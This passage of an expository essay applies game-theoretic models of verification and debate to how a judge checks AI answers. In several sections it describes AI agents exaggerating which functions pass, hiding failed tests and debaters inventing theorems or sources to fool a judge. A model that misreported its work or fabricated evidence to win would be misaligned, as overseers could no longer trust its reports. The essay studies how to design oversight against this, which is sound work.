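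The judge commits to a rule before the speaker talks. For each thing he might say, the rule specifies which fact she will check, which may be chosen at random, and which findings will lead her to accept his request. The speaker knows the rule and says whatever gives him the best chance of acceptance. She can punish a lie only by rejecting the request, so a speaker whose request is unjustified risks nothing by lying. The best rule minimizes the probability of a wrong verdict.

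### A limit that applies to every rule

Suppose the employer wants to hire only people who did well in both jobs. Ann did well in both, Ben only in the first, and Carl only in the second. Whatever rule the employer adopts, the probabilities that she makes a mistake about Ann, about Ben and about Carl add up to at least one.

To see why, consider each way the employer could respond to the statement Ann makes under the rule. Rejecting Ann is a mistake. If the employer accepts Ann after checking her first job, she would also accept Ben if he made the same statement, because his record in that job is just as good. If she accepts Ann after checking the second job, she would also accept Carl. If she accepts without checking, she would accept both men. Every response therefore involves at least one mistake, even if the rule chooses among responses at random. Ben and Carl may have better statements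 available, but those could only add to the total.

In general, let (*i*, *j*) be a justified pair of facts, and let (*i*, *s*) and (*t*, *j*) be two unjustified pairs that each share one fact with it. If μ is the probability of a wrong verdict for each pair, then

μ(*i*, *j*) + μ(*i*, *s*) + μ(*t*, *j*) ≥ 1.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle because the three pairs form an L on a grid with one fact on each axis. If all four possible work records are equally likely, the employer must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. She can keep her error rate to a quarter by rejecting everyone, by always checking the first job, or by checking one of the two jobs at random.

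The principle also leads to the best rule, through a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. The unknowns are the error probabilities for each possible speaker, which can't be negative. The programme minimises their average, weighted by how likely each speaker is, subject to one inequality for every L. Every rule satisfies these inequalities, so no rule can have a lower average error than the solution.

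Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some rule matches the solution by constructing one. The solution gives each unjustified speaker an allowance, the highest probability with which the judge may wrongly accept him. When someone claims the pair (*i*, *j*), the judge checks the first fact with a probability no higher than the smallest allowance among unjustified speakers whose first fact is *i*. She limits checks of the second fact in the same way, and she accepts only if the fact she checks matches the claim. An unjustified speaker can succeed only if he tells the truth about one fact and she checks that fact, so his probability of being accepted never exceeds his allowance. The inequalities ensure that the two limits and the permitted probability of rejecting the claim outright add up to at least one.

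With two facts, the judge never needs more randomness than a coin toss. After a claim that would justify acceptance, she either checks a particular fact, tosses a coin to decide which fact to check, tosses a coin to decide between checking one fact and rejecting, or rejects. The method still works if some errors matter more than others, so a developer who considers accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one can weight the errors accordingly.

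### Two worked examples

Suppose the worker has a score for each of the two jobs. The scores are independent, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he deserves the new job if they sum to at least 1. An employer who ignores what he says can check the first score and accept him if it is at least 1/2, but she will be wrong a quarter of the time.

She does better if she asks him to point to a score of at least *z* (where *z* ≥ 1/2) and checks it. This rule rejects deserving workers whose scores are both below *z*, with probability (2*z* − 1)²/2, and accepts undeserving workers who have one score above *z*, with probability (1 − *z*)². The total probability of error is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.

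The employer demands a score above 1/2 because the worker will show his better score. If that score is *t*, the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *t*, and the two sum to at least 1 with probability (2*t* − 1)/*t*. That probability is above 1/2 only when *t* is above 2/3.

She could instead ask for both scores and check one at random, accepting the worker if the claimed scores sum to at least 1 and the checked one is accurate. Every deserving worker would get the job, but undeserving workers would report one score truthfully, inflate the other and get the job half the time. Since half of all workers are undeserving, she would be wrong a quarter of the time, which is no better than ignoring what they say.

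The L-principle shows that no rule can have an error probability below 1/6. If a deserving worker's scores are both below 2/3, such as 0.6 and 0.5, lowering either score by 1/3 gives an undeserving worker, so the three form an L. The Ls for all such workers fill three triangles in the square of possible scores, each with an area of 1/18. The errors within these triangles must therefore have a total probability of at least 1/18. The square contains two more such sets of triangles, which brings the minimum to 3/18, or 1/6.

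In a different example, choosing which claim to check at random helps the judge. Suppose an answer rests on three yes-or-no claims, each equally likely to be true or false, and the judge should accept it if at least two are true. She can check only one. She asks the speaker to name two true claims, checks one of them at random, and accepts the answer if that claim is true. This way she accepts every answer she should. If only one claim is true, the speaker names it along with a false one, and the judge wrongly accepts the answer half of the time. Three of the eight possible combinations have exactly one true claim, so the judge is wrong with probability 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16, or about 19 percent.

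The best deterministic rule accepts an answer if the speaker can show that the first or second claim is true. It accepts every answer with at least two true claims, but it also wrongly accepts answers in which only the first or only the second is true. The judge is wrong in two of the eight cases, or 25 percent. The L-principle implies that any rule's errors total at least 1.5 of the eight cases, and a deterministic rule can only err in a whole number of cases, so two is the minimum.

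### When to leave the check to chance

Under a fixed rule, the speaker knows which fact the judge will check, so he can say anything about the others without being caught. A random check forces him to make claims about several facts before he knows which one she will check. But a liar who gets one of two facts right succeeds half of the time, whereas a demanding fixed threshold would stop many liars completely.

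Random checks are most useful when a single fact means little by itself. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Suppose each witness could have given any of ten equally likely accounts. A judge who hears one account learns nothing about whether the two differ. If the lawyer must first state both accounts and the judge then questions a random witness, the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent under the best rule that involves no randomness.

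Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for two facts whose values are spread evenly over a range, a fixed threshold for each fact is enough under two conditions. A higher value of either fact must always strengthen the case, and any average of two unjustified cases must also be unjustified. The second condition can fail when each fact has to meet its own minimum, as in much AI output, where a strong step in a proof doesn't make up for a broken one. In one of their examples, both facts take values from 1 to 5, and the case is unjustified if either value is 1 or if both are 2. A random check is wrong in 18 percent of cases, and the best fixed rule is wrong in 20 percent.

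With two facts, the judge can always keep her error rate at or below 1/3. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting all of them is wrong with probability δ. A random check accepts every justified request and at most half of the unjustified ones, so it is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. Both δ and (1 − δ)/2 equal 1/3 when δ is 1/3, and for any other δ one of them is lower. The judge can do no better than 1/3 when each fact has three equally likely values and the request is justified only if the two values match.

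This guarantee weakens as the number of facts grows. A speaker who lies about one fact out of *n* escapes a single random check with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. By the same reasoning, the best error rate the judge can guarantee with these two rules is (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). That is 40 percent for three facts and 47 percent for ten, close to the 50 percent she could guarantee without checking anything. One random check of a long AI answer therefore offers little protection if a single false claim makes the answer wrong.

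### Whether the judge needs to be bound

So far the judge has been bound to her rule. If she weren't, she might prefer to depart from it after hearing the speaker, and he would take that into account. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two facts, the best rule can still work when she isn't bound to it, because the speaker has a strategy that is best for him given the rule and that also makes following the rule best for her.

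The employer in the earlier example wants two good records, and all four combinations are equally likely. If she checks one job at random and everyone with exactly one good record claims to have two, the claim comes from people like Ann, Ben and Carl in equal numbers. Whichever job she checks, she finds a bad record a third of the time and correctly rejects the applicant. Otherwise the applicant is equally likely to be deserving or undeserving, so she may as well accept. Her overall chance of a mistake after hearing the claim is one in three, the same as if she rejected it outright, so she has no reason to abandon the rule.

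In general, the pattern of lies that supports the rule comes from the dual of the linear programme, a companion problem that assigns a weight to each L. But the speakers may have to spread their lies across the possible claims in exact proportions, even when they gain nothing by doing so. The game also has other equilibria that are worse for the judge. A developer who can program the judge's checking rule doesn't have to rely on a debater choosing the right pattern of lies.

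### Letting the speaker choose the evidence

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the speaker chooses which evidence to show. The judge decides in advance which evidence will persuade her, and the speaker shows it if he has it.

The judge no longer gains by randomizing. Suppose she accepted a piece of evidence 60 percent of the time. If most of the speakers relying on it had justified requests, she could do at least as well by accepting it more often. If most had unjustified requests, she could do at least as well by never accepting it. When the number of possible cases is finite, she could also follow any optimal rule without committing to it in advance. This result requires a yes-or-no verdict. With three possible verdicts, she may gain by promising a harsh response to weak evidence, but then prefer to relent when she sees it.

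In the example with two scores, the judge does just as well when the worker chooses which score she checks. She still demands a score above 2/3, the worker shows one if he has it, and she is wrong one time in six. The same holds whenever the best rule in the earlier model did not use randomness. Where randomness helped, she makes more errors if the speaker chooses. With three yes-or-no claims and a majority standard, her error rate rises from 3/16 to 1/4, because he no longer risks a check on a claim he would prefer to hide.

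The judge can also reduce her errors by accepting only certain combinations of evidence. Suppose there are five yes-or-no claims, each equally likely to be true or false, and the speaker deserves to win if at least three are true. He can prove any two that are true. A judge who accepts any two is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, or 31 percent.

Glazer and Rubinstein find a better rule, in which the judge divides the claims into a group of three and a group of two and requires both proofs to come from the same group. Any three true claims include at least two from the same group, so every deserving speaker still wins. A speaker with only two true claims wins in four of the ten possible cases. The judge's error rate falls to 12.5 percent, the lowest possible. The division can be arbitrary as long as both sides know it. By the same logic, a judge of AI arguments might learn more by specifying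 which pieces of evidence must appear together than by counting how many the debater can produce.

### A laboratory test

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, turned the two models into a card game. A sender sees two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the cards total at least 11, which is true of 36 of the 81 equally likely hands. He tells a receiver the value of each card, truthfully or not. In one version she then chooses a card to look at, and in the other he chooses one to show her. He earns 50 pence if she accepts the hand, and she earns 50 pence if she accepts a good hand or rejects a bad one. The 192 participants, half in each version, played 30 rounds with changing partners.

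Under the best rule in either version, the receiver accepts exactly those hands that contain a 7 or higher. This is the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 hands, so the receiver is right 81.5 percent of the time. However, the participants could not commit to a rule, and both versions also have equilibria in which the receiver does worse.

Senders mostly lied in the way the theory suggests. They reported only about a fifth of bad hands truthfully. When a bad hand contained a 7 or higher, they usually told the truth about the higher card and inflated the lower one enough to make the hand look good. They did this 79 percent of the time when they controlled which card the receiver saw, and 61 percent when the receiver controlled it.

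Senders who could choose which card to reveal showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. Receivers who could choose which card to check were less consistent. When the sender claimed a good hand, they checked the higher of two unequal claims only 65 percent of the time. They nearly always rejected the hand if they caught a false claim, and usually accepted it if the card matched the claim, even when the card's value was low.

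Receivers were right 76.7 percent of the time when the sender chose the card and 78.2 percent when they chose it themselves, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are below 81.5 percent, and further below what a receiver could have achieved against these senders, which was 82.7 percent when the sender chose the card and 85.3 percent when the receiver did. The table compares strategies when the receiver chose the card.

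| Receiver's strategy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Reject every hand | 56.2% |
| Ignore the claims, check a random card, accept a 6 or higher | 75.2% |
| What receivers actually did | 78.2% |
| Check a random card, accept if it matches and the claimed hand is good | 79.2% |
| Check the higher claim, accept if it matches and the claimed hand is good | 83.1% |
| The same, but only if the card is a 7 or higher | 84.8% |
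| Best possible response to these senders | 85.3% |

Receivers did only three percentage points better than if they had ignored the claims, out of a possible ten. Always checking the higher claim would have added about four points compared with checking one at random, and insisting on a 7 would have added nearly two more. The best strategies exceed the theoretical 81.5 percent partly because some senders admitted having bad hands. A model trained to win might be less honest, and even these senders became slightly less truthful about bad hands in later rounds.

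Who chose the card to check affected which mistakes receivers made. Receivers accepted 68 percent of the bad hands that contained a 7 or higher when senders chose the card, and 44 percent when receivers chose it. They accepted 43 percent of the good hands without such a card when senders chose, and 69 percent when receivers chose. In further sessions, where a total of 9 was enough for a good hand, receivers were right 83.0 percent of the time when senders chose and 87.1 percent when receivers chose. That difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.086).

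Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) extended the study, under the same title, to 540 participants and added games in which the receiver saw no cards. Receivers did significantly better with evidence than without it, and who chose the card again made no significant difference to their earnings. In both card games, though, the best rule involves no randomness, so the experiments don't test the cases where the theory predicts that a judge would do worse by letting the speaker choose.

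### When one check reveals everything

Part of the judge's difficulty comes from having to either accept or reject. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) consider a speaker whose payoff depends more generally on what the judge comes to believe, and find that a single check is sometimes enough to reveal everything the speaker knows.

In their example, a firm is hiring a programmer and can test either mathematics or coding. The candidate wants the firm's estimate of his total skill in the two subjects to be as high as possible. The firm asks him what share of that total is mathematics, then uses his answer as the probability of giving him the mathematics test. Suppose his skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. If he honestly answers 75 percent, the firm can work out both skills from either test, since a score of 0.6 in mathematics would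 imply 0.2 in coding.

If he answers 50 percent instead, a mathematics test makes the firm believe his total is 1.2, and a coding test makes it believe 0.4. The two tests are equally likely, so the average is 0.8, his true total. Any other false answer gives the same average, so he has nothing to gain by lying. The method also works when the firm doesn't know how skills are distributed among candidates, whereas the best rules in Glazer and Rubinstein's models require that knowledge.

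Carroll and Egorov identify exactly when full revelation is possible with two facts. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the speaker's payoff if the judge believes his facts are *a* and *b*. Set *V*(0, 0) to zero, and suppose that a speaker caught lying also gets zero. Someone whose true facts are *a* and 0 can earn *V*(*a*, 0) honestly. If he claims *a* and *b*, he earns *V*(*a*, *b*) whenever the judge checks the first fact. To deter him, she must check that fact with probability no higher than *V*(*a*, 0)/*V*(*a*, *b*). By the same argument, she must check the second with probability no higher than *V*(0, *b*)/*V*(*a*, *b*). The two probabilities have to sum to one, which is possible only if

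*V*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*).

If this condition holds for every pair of facts, one check is enough. It holds when the facts are substitutes, meaning that each adds less to the payoff when the other is already strong. For example, if only the better of two skills matters, the judge can check just the higher claim. The condition fails when the facts are complements. If only the weaker skill matters, someone with one strong skill has too much to gain by claiming that the other is strong too.

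When the verdict is yes or no, the speaker's payoff is 1 or 0, and the condition holds only if every justified request contains one fact that would justify it on its own. In the job example, two scores of 0.6 are enough together but neither is enough alone, so some errors are unavoidable.

This matters for how developers reward AI models. Suppose an AI agent writes ten functions and reports which of them work, and the judge can test only one. If the agent should earn one point per working function, the judge can test one of the reported functions at random and award a point for every reported function if the tested one works, or nothing if it fails. An agent with six working functions that claims all ten work earns 10 × 6/10 = 6 points on average, the same as if it had reported honestly. If the judge should instead accept the program only when all ten functions work, an agent with nine working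 functions can claim that all ten work and pass the single test nine times out of ten.

The points system only removes the gain from lying, so an agent that cares just about its average score is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. An agent that dislikes uncertain rewards prefers honesty. If the test sometimes passes broken functions, exaggerating raises the average score.

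## Two debaters and a limit on the arguments heard

In the checking problems above, only the speaker knew the facts. A debate adds an opponent who knows them too and wants the opposite verdict. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies how much an opponent helps a judge who can hear only two arguments in total.

### Five facts and two arguments

Five facts bear on a decision between two debaters, Dana and Eli. Each fact is equally likely to support either debater, which makes 32 equally likely states. The debater supported by at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five facts, and the judge knows none. Debaters can argue only by proving that a particular fact supports their own side, so they can't lie. The judge fixes a rule in advance that determines the winner for every possible pair of arguments.

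The problem would be trivial if the judge could hear three arguments, because Dana could prove three facts whenever she had them. Glazer and Rubinstein compare three formats in which the judge hears two arguments.

If only Dana speaks and proves two facts, the best rule is the one described earlier for a speaker with five claims, which requires both proofs to come from the same group. This rule gives the wrong answer in 4 of the 32 states.

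If Dana and Eli each prove one fact at the same time, the best rule makes five errors on average. One such rule arranges the facts in a circle and lets Eli win if his fact is next to Dana's. When Dana has three facts in a row, she proves the middle one and wins. But when she has facts 1, 2 and 4, she has to guess, because fact 1 loses to Eli's fact 5 and fact 2 loses to his fact 3. The debaters have to guess like this in ten states, and the wrong debater wins in half of them on average.

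If Dana speaks first and Eli replies, the best rule errs in only three states. An opponent therefore helps the judge if he can respond to what he has heard. When both speak at once, the judge does worse than with a single speaker. This is one of the best sequential rules:

| Dana proves | Eli wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
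| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 2, 3 and 5 support Dana. She proves fact 2. Eli would need fact 3 or 5 to defeat it and has neither, so Dana wins, as she should. If she had opened with fact 3, Eli could have defeated it with fact 4.

Suppose Dana has facts 1, 3 and 5, and Eli has only facts 2 and 4. Fact 2 defeats fact 1, and fact 4 defeats facts 3 and 5, so Dana loses a debate she should win, whichever fact she proves. The other two errors favour her. If she has only facts 1 and 2, she proves fact 1 and Eli has no winning reply. If she has only facts 3 and 4, she wins by proving fact 3.

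A counting argument shows why no sequential rule makes fewer than three errors. With each opening, Dana in effect claims to hold the fact she proves and every fact that would defeat it. She has five possible openings, but there are ten ways for her to hold exactly three facts. An opening that claims three facts covers one of those ten, while one that claims two covers three of them but also lets her win wrongly when she holds only those two.

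If no opening argument claims exactly two facts, the rule covers at most five of the ten cases and makes at least five errors. With one such opening, it covers at most seven cases and produces at least three wrong losses and one wrong win. With two, it covers at most nine and produces at least one wrong loss and two wrong wins. Three or more would produce at least three wrong wins, before counting any wrong losses. An opening that no reply could defeat would produce five wrong wins.

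The errors disappear if the debaters have more moves. Glazer and Rubinstein give a perfect rule in which Dana may either prove a fact or concede one. She then has ten possible openings, and each counts as a claim to hold a different set of three facts. Eli wins if he can disprove part of that claim.

### What a reply reveals

Under the rule in the table, the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers. Fact 4 defeats fact 3 but not fact 1, although every fact has the same weight and none gives information about another. Facts 4 and 5 defeat each other, so if Dana opens with one, Eli wins by replying with the other. Neither fact 1 nor fact 3 defeats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such pairs. An optimal rule has at most eight winning replies, and five facts form ten pairs, so at least two pairs have no winning reply.

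The rule works because a reply also shows what the debater could not prove. Suppose Dana proves fact 1 and Eli replies with fact 3. Taken literally, these arguments give each debater one fact and an even chance of having a majority. But Eli would have replied with fact 2 if he could, so fact 2 must support Dana. She therefore has at least two facts and a three in four chance of having a majority.

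If Eli instead replies with fact 2, the judge can infer that Dana must have had no safe argument, because she opened with one that he could defeat. Her chance of holding a majority is then only one in five. In both cases, the rule favours the debater who is more likely to be right. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this can hold in every case, so the judge has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the arguments.

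A judge who takes arguments literally loses most of this information. After hearing one fact from each side, such a judge could only toss a coin, except in the two states where one debater has no supporting fact to present. That makes 15 expected errors instead of three.

Literal reading also misleads the judge when there is only one speaker. If Dana proves two facts and the judge treats them as a random sample, the judge will put her chance of having a majority at 7/8, or about 88 percent. But she can prove two facts in 26 states and has a majority in only 16 of them, or about 62 percent.

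People seem to draw some of these inferences without being taught to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine an opponent who proves that education has worsened in Bangkok. The students could reply with equally good evidence of improvement in one other city. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. A distant reply can sound like an admission that the nearer evidence is unfavourable. These informal surveys asked which reply would persuade, not whether judges reach better verdicts.

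Listeners also differ in how much they infer. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a game in which a speaker has to show one of five sticks as evidence about the sticks' length. Weak evidence backfired only among participants who expected the speaker to show the strongest evidence available.

The best rule is also hard to put into words. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein argue that real rules must use terms the parties already share. With the five cities, a judge might require Eli to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This is the best sequential rule that uses only that distinction, and it leads to errors in seven states. A single speaker who had to prove two facts from the same group would mislead the judge in only four. Another equilibrium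 of the sequential game, in which the debaters go through the facts in numerical order, also produces seven errors.

### Choosing a rule for larger debates

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) generalises the problem. The judge has a list of possible scenarios and a probability for each. A scenario determines which arguments each debater can truthfully make and which debater should win. The judge publishes a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments, and the debaters respond as well as they can. The judge wants a rule with low error, which in the main version is the probability that the wrong debater wins. The debaters choose their arguments at the same time, but an "argument" can be a complete plan for a longer exchange.

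In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 supporting cases and an opponent can cite 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more. The politician has time to verify only four cases from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't tell who has more just from seeing that each did. But the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets of four, while the one with 8 can choose from only 70.

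The politician can exploit this difference by stating an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more cases can satisfy it more easily. Heckett and Conitzer's actual rule highlights about 0.45 percent of all possible sets at random, separately for each economist. A highlighted set beats one that isn't, and a coin toss made in advance decides the winner for each pair of highlighted sets. The economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the other has about 0.3. One of the 162 will almost always beat everything the opponent could present, so the politician chooses correctly more than 99.99 percent of the time.

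This rule requires each economist to know which cases the other can cite. If they don't, the politician can rank all possible sets of cases at random and favour whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The wrong economist then wins only if the highest-ranked available set is one of the 70 that economist can present, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. If each economist could cite only one case, the same method would fail 20 percent of the time, since the wrong economist has 8 of the 40 cases.

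Suppose the debater who should win always has at least *m* arguments and the other has at most *n*. When the debaters know each other's options, the lowest possible error falls faster than any power of *n*/*m*. When they don't, a random ranking keeps the error at or below *n*/(*m* + *n*), and in some games no rule can bring it below *n*/(2*m*).

When debaters' information is private, giving the deserving debater more arguments can even increase the judge's error. Heckett and Conitzer give an example based on rock-paper-scissors. Each debater has one argument, and the deserving debater's argument always beats the opponent's, so the judge makes no errors. If the deserving debater instead has all three arguments, they can no longer tell which one the opponent has, and no rule can have an error below one in six.

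Finding the best rule is hard. A computer can efficiently calculate the error of a given rule, but deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. The rule in the minimum-wage example would need a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

The very low error rates also depend on the right side having many more arguments, which is true by definition in the economists' model but often false of AI output. If a long proof contains one broken step, its defender can point to dozens of valid steps, while an honest critic has only one good argument. A rule that rewards the side with more arguments to choose from would favour the defender.

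### When truth-telling wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model AI debate using what they call a feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater proposes an answer. They then take turns revealing features, up to *N* each, and the judge estimates the answer from the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

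The true answer wins if it depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. If it depends on more than *N*, the true answer is not guaranteed to win. For the worst questions, the judge's error can reach its maximum in some worlds and average one half across all worlds. Kovařík and Carey give three examples of how a debate can fail.

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose an answer is right only if ten claims are all true, and each is as likely to be true as false. An honest debater who has time to prove five of them raises the judge's estimate only to 1/32, even if all ten are true. The opponent just has to avoid revealing the others.
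- **Unstable debates.** Suppose the question is whether an odd number of claims are true. If each claim is as likely to be true as false, the judge remains at even odds until the last one is known. If true claims are rare, the judge is nearly certain throughout but changes sides each time a debater reveals another true claim.
- **Distracting evidence.** A dishonest debater can point to a real but unlikely problem that an equally unlikely fact resolves. The honest debater has to spend a turn explaining it, or several turns if the explanation is long. With enough such problems, the debate ends before the main point comes up.

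If the result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A developer can check for such a change without knowing the right answer. In a feature debate, the error is at least half the gap between the estimates the judge would reach under optimal play in each order.

The warning sign can be absent, though. When the pieces of evidence are independent, each debater presents its strongest ones, and speaking order makes no difference. Suppose the right side has 20 pieces of evidence that each double the odds in its favour, and the wrong side has three that each quadruple the odds in its favour. All the evidence together favours the right side by about 16,000 to 1. But if each side can present only three pieces, a judge who starts at even odds will favour the wrong side by 8 to 1.

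For simplicity, Kovařík and Carey assume that this judge mistakenly treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. A more careful judge would also consider the evidence the debaters left out. If each debater presents their strongest evidence first, none of a side's remaining pieces can be stronger than the last one it presented. The remaining evidence can then change the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by at most the number of pieces left multiplied by the strength of the stronger of the two last arguments. To calculate this maximum, the judge has to know how many pieces are left.

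### When a model can invent arguments

These models all exclude successful lies. If Eli could fabricate a proof of any fact, he would win every debate under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, because every opening in the table has at least one winning reply. The judge would then be wrong in 16 of the 32 states, the same as if nobody had spoken. Heckett and Conitzer's rules could no longer distinguish between the two economists if both could pass off invented cases as real, because both would then have the same sets to choose from.

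Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because they expect the opponent to point out a lie and the judge to test and punish it. But this requires the opponent to recognise the lie and the judge's check to show that the claim is false. If a debater invents a theorem or a source, its opponent may know only that the theorem or source is unfamiliar.

Experimenters can bring a debate closer to the theory by limiting the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses stories in which two language models accuse different suspects. Both models have the same fixed pool of evidence, and their instructions forbid them to fabricate facts or bring in outside evidence. They can still interpret the evidence however they like, so the number of possible arguments has no fixed limit. The theory also assumes that debaters are physically unable to break such rules, and an instruction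 is a weaker constraint, especially if a model is rewarded for winning.

A judge can also refuse to credit claims that are easy to invent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one of the judge's prompts warns that a debater might cite results that don't exist. The judge must mark a mathematical solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without a full proof. This rule prevents a debater from winning with an invented theorem, but it also makes the judge reject correct solutions that cite real theorems without proving them in full.

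Models can also produce many claims for whichever side they have to defend. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and elite human debaters argue for assigned positions on British policy, each in conversation with one listener. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. After coaching, the debaters still changed listeners' views by 4.1 percentage points less than the AI did. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed.

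*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was. But among the most persuasive models, the prompt that worked best, which encouraged them to use information, also lowered the share of claims that were accurate. A judge who took a large number of arguments as a sign of truth, as in the minimum-wage example, could therefore reward the better writer.

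### When the judge does not know what could have been said

Even if nobody lies, a debater's silence reveals less when the debater may have had no proof, as with the prosecutor who had proof against only half the guilty defendants. When Eli answered fact 1 with fact 3, the judge concluded that fact 2 supported Dana. Suppose Eli can prove each fact in his favour only half the time, and the debaters otherwise argue as before. Dana's chance of holding a majority then falls from 75 percent to about 55 percent.

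The judge's scepticism should therefore depend on how much evidence the debater probably has. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves this for a single speaker who can hide evidence but not fake it. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, expecting the speaker to have more evidence never makes the judge respond more favourably to any message, whatever the judge's preferences. By this logic, the same short list of sources should impress a judge less if the model searched thousands of papers than if it searched ten. But if the judge overestimates how much the model searched, the judge will be too sceptical of an honest model that found little.

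Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies the same problem for large data sets. Suppose an AI agent ran 100 tests, of which 50 passed, and it reports all the passes but only 20 of the failures. A judge who knows the total can work out that the missing 30 tests failed. A judge who doesn't may think that the agent ran 70 tests and that 71 percent of them passed. Gao shows that attempts to mislead fail when the receiver knows how much data the sender has. When the receiver is unsure, senders with a lot of data and bad news gain by dropping observations. This hurts honest senders with good news but little data, because their reports look like those of the senders who dropped observations. Developers could reduce this problem by logging every test a debater runs and showing the judge the total.

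No such log can list every argument a model might have thought of. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers senders whose evidence has no known upper limit, so the receiver can never rule out that something is missing. An open-ended debate about policy or research strategy is closer to this case than to a dispute over five facts.

The debaters may not know the judge's rule either. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, Dana chooses her opening by working out which replies would defeat it. A model in training gets only verdicts and has to learn from them what the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) identifies cases in which two opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes.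 For any number *d* greater than 1, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct, but on which *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*.

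## When rivalry makes debaters reveal more

In Glazer and Rubinstein's game, having an opponent helped the judge even though the judge could hear only two arguments. Other economists have removed that limit and asked when two interested parties, each free to reveal as much as they like, tell the judge more than one would. Rivals often reveal everything, but sometimes they reveal less than they would if they cooperated.

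### Hard evidence on both sides

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who hold hard evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes the result: full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state of the world, some party wants that state known.

In court, this means adding a defence lawyer who can prove innocence whenever the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor proves guilt in the other cases, so the judge always sees a proof. She no longer has to infer anything from silence, as she did when the prosecutor was the only speaker.

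A debate with assigned sides always includes someone who wants the right answer known, but that debater may be unable to prove it. Suppose each lawyer has proof in only half of the cases that favour them. Then in every 100 cases, 15 guilty and 35 innocent defendants have no proof either way. The chance of guilt among these 50 is 30 percent, the same as the judge's initial belief, because both lawyers lack proof equally often. She acquits all 50 and is wrong about 15. She would also free 15 guilty people if the prosecutor had the same gaps in his evidence and no opponent. The defence's proof makes her certain that 35 other defendants are innocent, but she would have acquitted them anyway.

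### Whether each side can add to the other's evidence

Gentzkow and Kamenica compare what rival senders reveal with what the same senders would reveal if they colluded to maximise their combined payoff. The senders commit to public experiments, and running these does not itself reduce their payoffs.

In their example, two firms each sell a drug that works for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each firm can either publish a test that shows each consumer whether its drug will work for them or publish nothing. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from firm 1 and from firm 2.

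| | Firm 2 publishes nothing | Firm 2 publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 publishes its test | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

A firm that publishes its test wins some cautious consumers, but it loses the less cautious ones to its rival whenever its drug doesn't work. Each firm does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. A cartel would publish both tests and sell to 68 percent of consumers instead of 50.

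The outcome changes if each firm can also test the other's drug. Exposing the rival's failures raises a firm's share from 25 to 40 percent, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Critique similarly lets AI debaters expose flaws in each other's answers.

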